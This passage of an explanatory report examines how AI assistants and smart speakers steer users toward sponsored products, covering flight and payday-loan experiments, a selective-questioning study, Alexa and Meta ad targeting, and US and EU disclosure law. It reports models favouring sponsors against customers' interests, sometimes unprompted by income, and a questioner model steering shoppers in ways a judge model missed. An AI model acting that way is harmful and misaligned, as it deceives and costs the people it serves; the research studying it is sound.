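### Asking for a table when there is no page

Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could protect themselves. In the flight experiment, they kept the instruction to favour sponsors and added one of four short requests to the customer's message.

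| What the customer asked for | Sponsored picks, ten open models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing extra** | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| **Act as my independent travel adviser** | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| **Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors** | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| **Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule** | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| **List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one** | 1.0% | 0.0% |

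The request for a table worked best, and on the open models it cut the average overpayment from about $350 to $7.50. The request also included a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule worked almost as well without the table on the open models, so it may explain most of the reduction.

This is good news for people using a speaker without a screen, who can't see a table but can easily say "find me the cheapest one that gets there by Tuesday". An Echo Show could display the table, but a speaker without a screen would have to read out every option with its price, which is practical for two flights but not for a page of backpacks. A listener could instead ask for the cheapest suitable option and how much more the recommended one costs. That reduces the comparison to one or two numbers, though nobody seems to have tested it by voice.

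A rule about price suits flights because similar flights differ mainly in price. The cheapest backpack may fall apart, and a buyer who doesn't know what makes a good one can't give the assistant a precise rule. The experiment also gave the models the cheaper flight as an option. If an assistant's product search returns only sponsored backpacks, even a neutral table of them won't show the buyer any unsponsored alternatives.

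The defence works even less well against a "by the way" remark, because the cook who asks for a timer has no reason to add instructions about shopping. They can question the offer only after it has interrupted them. Neither paper tested a standing instruction, such as asking the assistant always to mention a cheaper alternative. This might help if the assistant remembered it and the operator let it override the system prompt.

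The comparison by Maier and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that a customer's short request outperforms anything the operator can do by rewriting the system prompt. The operator's best attempt, an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, reduced GPT-4o's sponsored picks from 45% to 26%, but the prompt still contained the sentence favouring sponsors. An operator that wanted to protect customers could delete that sentence or add the same rule about price.

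They also argue that the defence wouldn't help people offered payday loans, because someone in financial distress can't easily compare options. That seems plausible, but they tested the four requests only on flights. A request to compare the total cost of every way to cover the rent might still help people who thought to make it.

### Whom the assistant works for, and what it asks

In *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) varied the party that an AI shopping agent worked for and reported that the assigned role induced sponsorship bias in its recommendations. If this also holds for smart speakers, an operator could tilt an assistant's recommendations by describing it as the shop's representative, even when the system prompt doesn't mention favouring sponsors.

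Telling models to favour the customer instead does not reliably stop them from recommending sponsored options. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's best interests, most recommended sponsored flights less often, but many still did so at rates well above zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended them more often, often in over 90% of trials.

The companies behind these models have since released newer ones, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the flight experiments on the latest versions. The most recent model in the replication, Qwen3.6-35B from April 2026, still picked the sponsored flight 73% of the time and interrupted 95% of customers who had already chosen.

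A small test with a newer model was more encouraging. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) had GPT-6 Sol ask a simulated shopper one question about what they wanted. A separate recommender, which didn't know who the sponsor was, then chose between two products. When Li told GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from one product but that the model should remain helpful, its questions stayed fair in 39 of 40 cases and none of the final choices changed.

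Li then told the questioner to ask about the sponsor's strength and avoid the rival's, and sponsored picks rose from 40% to 70%. In one example, the sponsor's headphones are more comfortable, the rival's are better in some other way, such as sound quality, and both have the same battery life. If the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, a shopper who cares most about sound may truthfully answer "comfort". The recommender then picks the sponsor's pair, even though the shopper would have preferred the rival's.

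This trick would suit a smart speaker, since a short question sounds helpful and the shopper can't see which features it left out. It would also be hard to catch. In 20 of these conversations, a judge model rated every final recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although a separate check on whether the question covered both products' strengths did flag the problem. Li's test used artificial shoppers and products and a deliberately biased question, so it shows that the method can work but not whether any company uses it.

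All these experiments measured what models recommend rather than what people buy. Li cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. Substantially more people chose sponsored e-books when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books were placed in search results. The people the chatbot persuaded weren't significantly less willing to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so it is less clear that they ended up worse off.

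### Were the models only following instructions?

One could object that the models did what their operator asked. A booking site is entitled to promote its partners, and few businesses would want a model that ignored reasonable instructions. The objection has some force in the first experiment, where the model could name only one flight. A model asked to prioritise sponsors may reasonably conclude that it should name the sponsor's flight.

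But obedience doesn't explain why models given the same instructions ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, or why models steered richer customers more, since the instructions didn't mention income. In the payday-loan test, the operator asked for promotion only when it was necessary for the user's benefit. A model that followed this carefully would almost never have promoted the lenders, and only Claude behaved that way. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that models can weigh the potential harm before complying.

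Where the objection holds, it moves responsibility from the model to the company that wrote the prompt, but the customer still pays $750 too much. Wu and colleagues would hold the companies that deploy these models accountable as well as those that build them, because most of the models served customers better when the prompt told them to. The operator's conflict of interest also matters more when a model follows its prompt. A shop with human salespeople would have to train or pay them to push a product, and some might refuse, whereas an operator can change what millions of speakers recommend by editing one sentence in the prompt.

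Parties other than the operator also influence the model. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers and toolmakers shape an agent's behaviour as well as its user, so no single party has its full loyalty. Shops can also mislead an assistant with sponsored placements and pre-selected extras, even if its operator set it up to serve the buyer. *CAVEAT* (2026) examines this problem.

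Users are unlikely to be able to tell which of these influences shaped a recommendation. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, note that Amazon doesn't tell people who use Alexa for Shopping whether its recommendations prioritise their interests or Amazon's profit margins and advertising relationships. If the assistant's system prompt did include an instruction to favour sponsors, shoppers would see the recommendation but not the instruction.

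## How what a device hears and sees is used to target suggestions

To target a suggestion, a company has to work out who might want it and when to make it. Smart speakers help because people constantly tell them what they want. WashU's *How Alexa is listening* gives the example of someone who asks a speaker for a Rolling Stones song and later sees an Instagram ad for the band's posters. The request was enough to choose the ad without a secret recording. This can still feel like eavesdropping, and many owners suspect that the speakers also use everything else said in the room.

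There is good evidence that Amazon uses requests to Alexa to choose advertisements, but no comparable evidence that it sells the conversations Echo speakers overhear. The two audits described below tested only what people say to an assistant, so they can't rule out such sales.

### From a request to an advertisement

An Echo listens all the time, but mostly just for its wake word, which it recognises without Amazon's servers. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device doesn't store audio or send it to the cloud until it detects that word or someone presses a button. It then streams the request and a fraction of a second of sound from before the wake word. Amazon's servers check the recording for the wake word again and stop processing it if they don't find it. A person called Alex or a voice on television can still set off a recording by mistake.

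When someone says, "Alexa, order paper towels," Amazon turns the recording into text, takes the order and keeps a record of it. It infers interests from such records, perhaps in cleaning products, and uses those interests to choose ads on the Echo, in its shop or on other websites.

| | Example | What reaches the company | Documented use in advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recorded request** | An order for paper towels | The recording, a transcript and the order | Amazon says requests like this can inform ads |
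| **Continuous sensing** | An Echo listening for its wake word | No audio until the device detects the word | None found |
| **Inference** | "Interested in pet supplies" | Nothing new, since the company works it out from records it holds | Amazon uses inferred interests to choose ads |

Even after customers delete their recordings and transcripts, Amazon may keep records of what Alexa did for them and which products they searched for. The company doesn't explain whether it also deletes any interests it inferred from their requests.

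Customers who turn off interest-based ads may still get personalised recommendations. An offer of Amazon's own music service could therefore draw on past requests if Amazon treats it as a recommendation. The setting also doesn't cover ads in Amazon Music or on Fire TV, even when someone uses those services through Alexa.

With Alexa+, Amazon can also share some of this information with outside developers. If a user asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, Amazon may tell the developer about the user's earlier conversations on snorkelling gear and beaches. That might improve the playlist, but the user may not expect a music company to learn about those conversations.

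### An audit with nine invented customers

In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what happens to data after it leaves the speaker. They set up nine Echos for nine invented customers, or personas, each with a single interest such as fashion, pets or religion. Every persona had its own Amazon account and internet address. For each one, a computer voice spoke to the 50 most-reviewed skills in the relevant category. A tenth persona, the control, used no skills.

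The researchers then visited popular websites while logged in to each persona's Amazon account. Many websites sell advertising space by instant auction, and some of these auctions reveal the bids to the visitor's browser. An advertiser that knows something useful about a visitor will usually bid more, so higher bids suggest that information about the persona has reached the advertising system. The table compares each persona's bids with the control's.

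| Persona | Median bid | Average bid | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pets and animals** | 5.2 times | 1.5 times | Yes |
| **Religion and spirituality** | 4.0 times | 2.1 times | Yes |
| **Connected car** | 3.3 times | 1.7 times | Yes |
| **Dating** | 3.3 times | 1.3 times | Yes |
| **Navigation and trip planning** | 3.3 times | 1.7 times | Yes |
| **Fashion and style** | 3.0 times | 2.6 times | Yes |
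| **Smart home** | 2.4 times | 1.4 times | No |
| **Wine and beverages** | 2.2 times | 2.0 times | No |
| **Health and fitness** | 1.9 times | 2.0 times | No |

A two- to fivefold rise in the typical bid describes the results better than the finding that news coverage focused on, that advertisers bid up to 30 times more. The 30-fold figure compares the highest bids for the health persona with the control's average bid, and the health persona is one of the three whose bids were not significantly higher overall.

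Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids, which rose only after the computer voice had used the skills. This makes it more likely that the conversations with Alexa caused the increase. However, there was only one account per interest, so something odd about an account could have affected its result.

The most direct evidence came from Amazon, which lets customers request a copy of their data, including the advertising interests it has inferred. The researchers requested this data for every persona, and Amazon listed interests for three of them. The fashion persona's interests included fashion and beauty products. The smart-home persona's first list included electronics, DIY and kitchen goods. A few weeks later, Amazon had dropped electronics and added pet supplies, although this persona had used only smart-home skills.

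Some of the ads also matched the personas. Amazon's ads for a dehumidifier appeared seven times, and only for the health persona, which had used an air-quality skill. But the religious persona repeatedly got ads for a Kindle and a wifi router, which have no obvious connection with religion.

### What Amazon disputed and what it admitted

Amazon said many of the researchers' conclusions rested on "inaccurate inferences or speculation", according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo voice data used for ad targeting, researchers say*. The company said it does not share Alexa requests with advertising networks and is not in the business of selling customers' personal information. But it acknowledged that ordering paper towels or playing a song through Alexa may affect the ads people see on Amazon and on other sites where it places ads.

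These statements can all be true, because Amazon can infer that someone likes fashion and let a clothing company pay to reach people like them without telling the company what anyone said to Alexa. A magazine similarly sells space to advertisers without giving them its subscribers' names.

The audit's evidence that Amazon passes data to others is weaker than its evidence that Amazon uses the data itself. The researchers saw 41 advertising companies match their cookies, the small files that identify a browser, with Amazon's. Matching helps companies recognise the same person, but it doesn't show what else they exchange. The researchers also found that these companies bid more than others for most personas. However, at least one of the control's figures in that comparison must be wrong, because its median bid from the other advertisers is more than five times the average, which is impossible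 unless some bids were negative.

Tom's Guide took Amazon's denial as a possible hint that skill developers were responsible for the targeting. The navigation persona is evidence against this, because its skills contacted only Amazon's servers and advertisers' bids to show it ads still rose significantly.

Iqbal and colleagues found no clear statement that Amazon uses interactions with Alexa to target ads. After they released an early version of their paper, Amazon changed its Alexa privacy pages to disclose that it does.

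### Buying things and asking questions

In *Echoes of Privacy*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024) tested which kinds of Alexa requests lead Amazon to assign interests to an account. They covered seven interests, with ten new accounts for each, and compared factual questions with commands such as adding a product to a shopping list. The commands always led Amazon to assign the matching interest, after about eight days on average, but the questions never did. Someone who added dog food to a list would have been labelled a likely buyer of pet supplies, while someone who only asked about dogs would not.

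Amazon inferred the same interests about as quickly when the same commands were typed on its website, so using a speaker revealed no more in this respect than typing did. However, people may shop or make lists more often when they can do it by talking.

The results for other assistants were different. The researchers found no sign that Apple built profiles from requests to Siri. Google adjusted its guesses about people's home ownership, education and relationships after voice queries, but many of its guesses had little to do with what people had said. Within a week, Google had labelled 195 of 200 new, unused accounts "Homeowners" and 195 "Not Parents". A suggestion based on a label like that may not suit the user, even if it sounds personal.

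These tests could detect only the labels that companies disclose, and they predate Alexa+. Amazon now uses past conversations to personalise some suggestions, as with the toppings in its pizza ad. A question that did not affect someone's advertising profile in 2024 might affect it now.

### The end of an option to keep recordings at home

SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that on 28 March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that let some Echo owners keep their voice recordings out of its cloud. The setting, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", worked on only three models, in the United States and in English, and Amazon said that less than 0.03% of customers used it. The company explained that Alexa's new generative AI features rely on cloud processing.

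Amazon moved these customers to the "Don't save recordings" setting. Under this setting, Amazon deletes the audio after handling the request but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last request in that chat. Alexa also stops recognising individual voices.

The change probably made little difference to advertising. Amazon has to know that someone ordered paper towels to deliver them, whichever computer turned the speech into text. The audits also suggest that Amazon targets ads using what people do through Alexa rather than how they sound. The loss of privacy is more serious, because a voice can reveal someone's age, health or mood. Iqbal and colleagues note that Amazon had patented the use of voice recordings for targeted advertising but was not directly using them that way at the time.

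Umar Iqbal, who led the first audit, accepts that small speakers can't run large AI models. But he told WashU that companies could still give people more control over their data, and pointed to Apple's more selective use of the cloud.

### What Meta and Amazon say about wearables

Meta sells Ray-Ban and Oakley camera glasses that let wearers talk to its assistant, Meta AI. According to Meta's *AI Glasses Legal*, the assistant starts when the glasses detect a wake word such as "Hey Meta" or the wearer presses the touchpad. Meta transcribes recordings of wearers' requests to the assistant.

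In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalise the content and ads they see (quoted by 9to5Mac). The change includes conversations through the Ray-Ban Display glasses (Roytburg, 2025). In Meta's example, someone who chats with the assistant about hiking might start to see ads for hiking boots (quoted by UploadVR). Meta says it won't target ads using conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation.

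Users can't opt out of Meta using their AI chats to target ads, according to Gadget Review's *Meta’s AI Assistant To Spy On Your Chats For Targeted Advertising*, although the change did not apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Using Your AI Chatbot Conversations for the Ad Algorithm* reports that Meta will also use voice recordings, photos and videos from its glasses. Meta's quoted wording refers only to interactions with its AI. That clearly covers a wearer's question about a pair of boots in view, but less clearly an ordinary holiday photo.

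Bee, a small wearable whose maker Amazon bought in 2025, works from whole conversations as well as direct requests. Amazon says it learns from conversations, emails and other information the owner shares, then offers insights and suggested actions. Bee processes speech as people talk and doesn't store the audio, so no one can replay it later. But advertising doesn't need the audio, because a note that the owner plans to redecorate would be enough to suggest paint.

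Bee's privacy policy gives owners little reassurance about this. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* found that as of September 2025, Bee had not "sold" personal information in the past year but had "shared" limited data with advertisers to make ads more relevant and measure how well they worked. Similar wording in Amazon's *Privacy Notice* (2026) refers to identifiers that help Amazon advertise its own products, so Bee may have shared similar identifiers rather than details of conversations. Bee's website now uses this general notice as its privacy policy. The notice allows interest-based advertising, and its advertising sections make no exception for Bee.

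None of these policies and reports documents a wearable that makes paid suggestions unprompted. Meta's ads appear later, in Facebook and Instagram feeds. Bee suggests actions unprompted, but there is no sign that anyone pays for those suggestions. So far, the documented commercial use of wearables is collecting information for ads that people see elsewhere.

### What glasses can infer from a street or a shop

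*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system for proactive smart glasses that uses video, sound, movement and location to guess what the wearer needs. It can give the next bus time as the wearer approaches a stop, suggest dishes in a restaurant, or compare online prices while they shop. Of the 20 people who tried it, 85% were satisfied and willing to use it in daily life.

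Running the camera constantly would use too much power, so ProAgent uses lower-power sensors to determine when to take pictures. In the team's tests, taking pictures less often made little difference when people stayed still, but caused the system to miss important events when they moved around. A useful assistant therefore needs its camera most when the wearer is out around shops and strangers.

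The researchers also tried existing AI models on this task and found that the models often interrupted unnecessarily or missed moments when help was needed. Detecting an object near someone is a poor guide to what that person wants. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 out of 1,000 people wearing smart glasses want new running shoes. During the day, the glasses detect running shoes near 18 of those 20, but also near 588 of the other 980, mostly on other people's feet. Only 18 of the 606 wearers who came near running shoes, or about 3%, want a pair, which is only slightly higher than the 2% among all wearers.

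A spoken request is much better evidence. If 10 of the 20 people who want running shoes ask the assistant about them, and 5 of the others also ask, two-thirds of those who ask want a pair. Glasses could improve on the first calculation by detecting that someone has picked up a shoe and turned it over to find the price. That requires closer and longer observation, so companies that want to target suggestions well have a reason to watch people more.

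ProAgent's designers want it to help the wearer, for example by comparing prices in a shop. A seller could use the same information to make an offer just before the wearer puts down a shoe.

### Hunger, fatigue and place

Older forms of advertising often reach people at the wrong time. EMARKETER's *Amazon eyes ads and subscriptions to monetize Alexa+* points out that Alexa+ reaches them at home at revealing moments, such as when they reorder something, which allows "deeply targeted advertising". A wearable could also detect where they are and what they are doing.

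Home devices can already detect some of the signs that could be used to time an advertisement. Owners can set an Echo to detect coughing or snoring and respond by, for example, turning on a light. Amazon says the device does this without storing the audio or sending it to the cloud. Connected lights and thermostats also report to Alexa, even when someone adjusts them by hand, and Amazon may keep their history to improve its suggestions. A light that is often on at three in the morning suggests that someone isn't sleeping well. No source here shows Amazon or Meta using such signs to time an advertisement.

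It would be hard to tell from acceptance alone whether a well-timed suggestion had bypassed someone's judgment. A hungry person is more likely to accept an offer of dinner, but also has a better reason to want one. What people agree to, and whether they keep it, is more informative. If tired people accept a yearly subscription at midnight and many cancel it the next morning, the timing probably bypassed their judgment. If they are still happy with it a month later, the offer may have arrived when they had time to listen.

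The risks are greatest when the subject is painful. Iqbal told KOAA that questions to a pregnancy-tracking skill might lead to ads related to pregnancy. Mozilla's *Amazon Echo Pop* describes a hypothetical woman who orders a pregnancy test through Alexa, sees ads for cribs and nappies, and then loses the pregnancy. Both cases are hypothetical, but seeing baby ads after ordering a test fits the finding that shopping commands reliably produce advertising interests. Excluding health conversations, as Meta promises to do, helps only if the company also ignores other clues, such as the waiting room of a fertility clinic, which a camera might capture even if the wearer never mentions it.

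### Guests, bystanders and children

The person who sets up a speaker agrees to the company's terms, but everyone in the house can talk to it. If a guest adds dog food to the shopping list, Amazon may conclude that the host has a dog. That is harmless, but if a teenager orders something private through the family's Echo, related ads could appear on the kitchen display, where their parents would see them.

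Amazon turns on Follow-Up Mode for people who join Alexa+. This mode keeps the microphone open after a reply, which makes it easier to record someone by accident. Amazon warns that if someone asks Alexa a question and then speaks to another person, Alexa may treat the remark as another request. A light shows that the device is recording, but a visitor may not know what it means.

Wearables can pick up the speech of people who haven't entered the owner's home. Bee has a green recording light, but BGR notes that it isn't immediately visible, especially on someone's wrist. Amazon's privacy notice treats using its services as consent to its practices. A friend who talks about a divorce over lunch with a Bee owner hasn't used any Amazon service, yet Bee may learn from what they say. The owner can change Bee's settings or delete its notes, but the friend may not know that the notes exist.

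Amazon offers a children's version of Alexa with voice purchasing turned off, and says it doesn't sell children's personal information for advertising. On a shared Echo, a child can get this version when Alexa recognises their voice. Amazon acknowledges that voice recognition sometimes fails, in which case the child gets the ordinary version without parental controls. Even a ban on advertising to minors would be hard to apply if the device can't tell who is speaking. The child's requests may also count as the parent's, so a five-year-old who keeps adding toys to the shopping list could add toys and games to the interests recorded for an adult's account.

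## Whether a label on a spoken advertisement works

Someone who hears Alexa recommend a blender can't tell whether the maker paid for the recommendation. The simplest remedy is a label that tells the listener the suggestion is an advertisement. A label costs little, lets the company keep selling, and leaves people free to accept an offer they like. But it helps only if people notice it, understand that somebody paid, and hear it before they choose.

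The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, judges labels by a similar standard. Under its staff's guide to native advertising (ads that resemble the material around them), a label's success depends on whether consumers "recognize the native ad as an ad," so a company can't defend a label just by proving that it was there. Under the guide, advertisers should improve a label if a significant minority of reasonable consumers miss or misunderstand it.

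The guide recommends putting the label shortly before the advertising message, because people are more likely to miss one that comes during or after it. A label can also come too early, as when the only notice for a promotion near the end of a long video appears at the start. Amazon's Agentic Ads could have this problem, since a user might hear the word "sponsored", discuss pizza toppings for several minutes and then be offered a side dish. Someone who walks into the kitchen halfway through would not have heard the label.

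### Ways to label a suggestion on a speaker

No published experiment seems to have compared different ad labels on a smart speaker. The judgments in this table are based on how the devices work and on evidence from other media.

| Form of label | Will people notice it? | Will they know that somebody paid? | Will it come before the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spoken phrase before the suggestion** | Probably | Yes, if the words are plain | Yes |
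| **Spoken phrase after the suggestion** | Less often, since they may have stopped listening | Yes, if the words are plain | Not always |
| **A different voice for ads** | Probably | Only if they have learned what it means | Yes |
| **A tone** | Perhaps | Only if they have learned what it means | Yes |
| **A coloured light** | Only if they are looking at the speaker | Only if they have learned what it means | Yes |
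| **A notice in the app** | Rarely | Yes, if they read it | Rarely |

A spoken phrase before the suggestion is the best single choice. A different voice has the advantage of lasting as long as the ad, so it could remind people throughout a conversation that they are still hearing one. However, vehicle-advertising guidelines reprinted in The newsLINK Group's *2025-2026 Pub. 4 Directory* list different voices among the things that can make an audio disclaimer confusing. The guidelines address a separate problem, a disclaimer read in a different voice from the ad, but they are a reason to test a different voice before relying on it. An assistant could also use both, with a phrase to explain what the new voice means.

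A label's wording matters as much as its timing. According to the FTC guide, people are likely to understand "Ad" or "Paid Advertisement", but "Promoted" is ambiguous at best, and "Sponsored by" or "Brought to you by" may suggest that a company funded something without influencing it. *Endorsements on Social Media* (2018) studied affiliate marketing, in which someone earns a commission on products they recommend. Only about 10% of affiliate content on YouTube and Pinterest carried any disclosure. In a test with 1,791 people, users failed to understand the shorter labels that gave no explanation.

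Suppose a user asks Alexa for a good blender, and Whirl, an invented company, has paid for first place. A weak disclosure might be: "The Whirl 500 is a great choice for smoothies. It's $89 and can be here on Thursday. Shall I order it? This recommendation was brought to you by Whirl." The disclosure comes after the offer to order, so the user may say yes before hearing it. Even a user who hears it may not realise that Whirl paid to be chosen.

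A strong version would be: "This is an ad. Whirl paid to have its blender mentioned first. The Whirl 500 costs $89 and can be here on Thursday. Would you like to hear about one that isn't an ad?" At an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words a minute, the first two sentences, which make up the disclosure, take about five seconds. That is less than two seconds longer than the weak disclosure. The closing question matters because a listener who distrusts the ad needs an easy way to get something else.

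The company would have to add these words with ordinary software rather than a language model, because the models Wu and colleagues tested usually didn't mention the sponsorship.

### What American law requires

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. An ad can break this rule through its format alone, even if all its claims about the product are true. The FTC (2015) explained when it issued its policy on such ads that knowing something is an ad is likely to change how much weight people give it. Telling people afterwards may not help the advertiser, because a deceptive first contact can itself break the law.

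In June 2013, more than a year before Amazon released the first Echo, FTC staff wrote to search companies about paid results that had become hard to recognise. Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After “Decline In Compliance”* quotes their advice that a search engine that delivers results by voice should make an audio disclosure that ordinary listeners can hear and understand. In its announcement, the FTC mentioned voice assistants on mobile devices and advised companies to keep paid results distinguishable whatever form search took in future.

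FTC staff sent the same advice to 17 specialised services for shopping, travel and local business. The covering letter from Engle (2013), who oversaw advertising practices, asked them to set ads apart or otherwise make clear that payment partly determines the results. An assistant that answers a request for a blender does much the same job as a shopping search engine. But the letters were guidance, and Engle told Search Engine Land that in any enforcement case the FTC would have to prove that a practice was deceptive.

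The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) call for a spoken disclosure when the endorsement that needs it is spoken, at a volume, speed and cadence that ordinary people can easily follow. If the endorsement uses both sound and pictures, the disclosure should too. A "Sponsored" label on an Echo Show's screen would therefore not be enough if Alexa recommended the product aloud. Disclosures in interactive media should also be "unavoidable". Under the guides, a disclosure that an influencer puts behind a link marked "more" does not meet that standard, and a notice in the Alexa app would be even easier to miss.

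When an endorsement targets a particular group, such as older adults, the FTC asks whether members of that group would notice and understand the disclosure. This could matter for a speaker sold to people with poor hearing. The FTC rule on pay-per-call telephone services requires certain messages to be at least as loud as the advertisement and no faster, which is a test a regulator could apply to a recording.

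It is less certain that these guides cover an assistant's suggestions. An endorsement is a promotional message that people are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. A well-known racing driver who praises a tyre is an endorser, but an unknown announcer who speaks for a drug company isn't. A listener who asks Alexa to recommend a blender probably takes the answer as Amazon's own judgment, like the driver's view of the tyre. If Alexa opens with "This is an ad from Whirl", it sounds more like an announcer speaking for the advertiser.

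Where the guides apply, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2025) requires clear disclosure of any connection that the audience wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the endorsement. In a nearby example, a headphone review site ranks products higher because their sellers have a relationship with the site, which the regulations treat as misleading. An assistant that called a product "a top result" because its maker had paid would be doing something similar.

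American law requires much less of a platform that promotes its own service. When Alexa offers Amazon Music, Amazon is both the adviser and the advertiser, so the endorsement guides mostly don't apply. Section 5 still applies, but a plain offer of a free trial is unlikely to mislead anyone about its source, because most listeners already know that Alexa's maker wants to sell them Amazon Music. The FTC would have a stronger case if Alexa falsely claimed to have compared all the music services and found Amazon's the best for the listener.

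### The Prime settlement and other enforcement

The FTC's largest case about upselling at Amazon concerned Prime subscriptions, not hidden sponsors. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. The settlement resolved charges that it had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and made it hard for them to cancel. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. The FTC relied on section 5 of the FTC Act and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to explain the terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

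A label reading "This is an offer from Amazon" would not have helped these customers, who already knew that Amazon was selling Prime. According to the FTC, the problem was the sign-up screens, some of which made it hard to buy a product without joining. The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime, so Amazon can no longer label the choice "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Before anyone joins, Amazon must disclose the price, the renewal terms and how to cancel. It must also let people cancel by the same method they used to sign up.

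The settlement covers only Prime, but its requirements would also suit other subscriptions that Alexa offers aloud. A cook who says "yes" to a free music trial may have heard only the word "free". Before accepting that answer, Alexa should say how much the subscription will cost once the trial ends and when the first charge is due. Park and colleagues found that listeners remember prices poorly, so it would help to send the terms in writing as well. Anyone who subscribes by voice should also be able to cancel with a short spoken request.

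No regulator appears to have brought a case over an unlabelled ad spoken by a home assistant or included in a chatbot's answer. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". The FTC had charged them with deceiving customers through false claims about what they were offering, not with failing to label an ad.

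A proposed policy statement that the FTC (2026) opened for comment in July 2026 could matter more. It concerns companies that secretly manipulate what their AI systems produce. The agency presented it mainly as a response to ideological bias, and PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes its criticism of Colorado's AI law. But according to the law firm Reed Smith, in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), the proposal also lists profit as a possible motive for steering a system away from what users expect, and applies the same legal test whatever the motive.

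Under that reasoning, a company that secretly told its assistant to favour a sponsor could be deceiving its users. It could avoid this by disclosing the practice, but the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that a mention in the terms of service or a single notice in fine print would not be enough. The further the practice departs from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure would have to be. Comments on the draft statement closed on 31 July. Even a final statement would only set out how the FTC interprets section 5, and a court could disagree.

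### What European law requires

Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users tell, clearly and in real time, that each advertisement is an advertisement. Users must also be able to find out on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if that was someone else, and the main factors used to target them. A speaker could say aloud that a message is an ad, whom it is for, and who paid for it, then explain the targeting when someone asks, "Why did I get this ad?"

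The Act defines an advertisement as information that a platform is paid to promote. Alexa's offer of Amazon's own music service falls outside Article 26 because nobody pays Amazon to promote it.

The article may not cover every assistant either. It applies to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information their users provide and spread it to the public. Amazon's shop fits this definition because it publishes other sellers' listings, and the European Commission designated it a very large online platform in 2023. When Alexa reads out a sponsored listing, it is arguably another interface to that shop. The argument is weaker for a restaurant's ad during a conversation about dinner, since an assistant that composes its own answers isn't obviously publishing what users supplied. No court appears to have settled the question.

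The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive avoids this difficulty because it applies to any business dealing with consumers. Under Article 7, hiding the commercial intent of a practice is misleading if the context doesn't make that intent apparent and the omission is likely to change what the average consumer decides. The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including paid promotion in editorial content when neither the content itself nor recognisable images or sounds make the payment clear. Since 2022 the list has also included search results that fail to disclose paid advertising or payments for a higher ranking.

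These rules treat Alexa's suggestions differently depending on whether they are search results. A request for a blender is a search, and the directive defines ranking regardless of the technology used to communicate it, so the ban on hidden payments for ranking should apply to a spoken answer. A paid remark after a cooking timer isn't a search result, but Article 7 can cover it. A regulator would then have to show that hiding the commercial intent was likely to affect people's decisions.

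Article 7 can also cover a platform's promotion of its own service, so the directive is broader than Article 26 on this point. Amazon's commercial interest is obvious in an offer of a month of Amazon Music Unlimited, but it was harder to recognise when Alexa+ answered Newton's question about music trends with podcasts on Amazon Music. A regulator could reasonably ask whether an average listener would have understood that answer as a promotion.

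### How often people recognise a labelled ad

In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans had 242 people read an advertisement designed to look like an online news story, and varied the wording and position of its label. Only 17 people (7%) recognised the story as advertising. Labels that used the words "advertising" or "sponsored" worked better than vaguer ones.

A second experiment tracked the eyes of 60 readers and helps explain why so many missed the label. About 90% looked at it when it appeared in the middle of the story, compared with about 40% when it was at the top, where publishers often put it. Readers skipped the top label on their way to the text. A listener can't skip a spoken phrase, which may be the best reason to expect labels to work better on a speaker than on a page. But people can stop paying attention to a phrase they hear often.

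Readers who recognised the ad also tended to rate it less favourably. A useful label should sometimes have this effect, but the effect gives companies a reason to choose a weak label.

Chatbots are a harder case because the ad can be part of a sentence that also helps the user. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a text chatbot that worked products into its answers and tested it on 179 people, who thought the study was about the chatbot's personality. One group saw no ads, another saw unlabelled ads, and a third saw the same kind of ads with a blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of the answer. People completed tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter, then used the chatbot freely for a few minutes.

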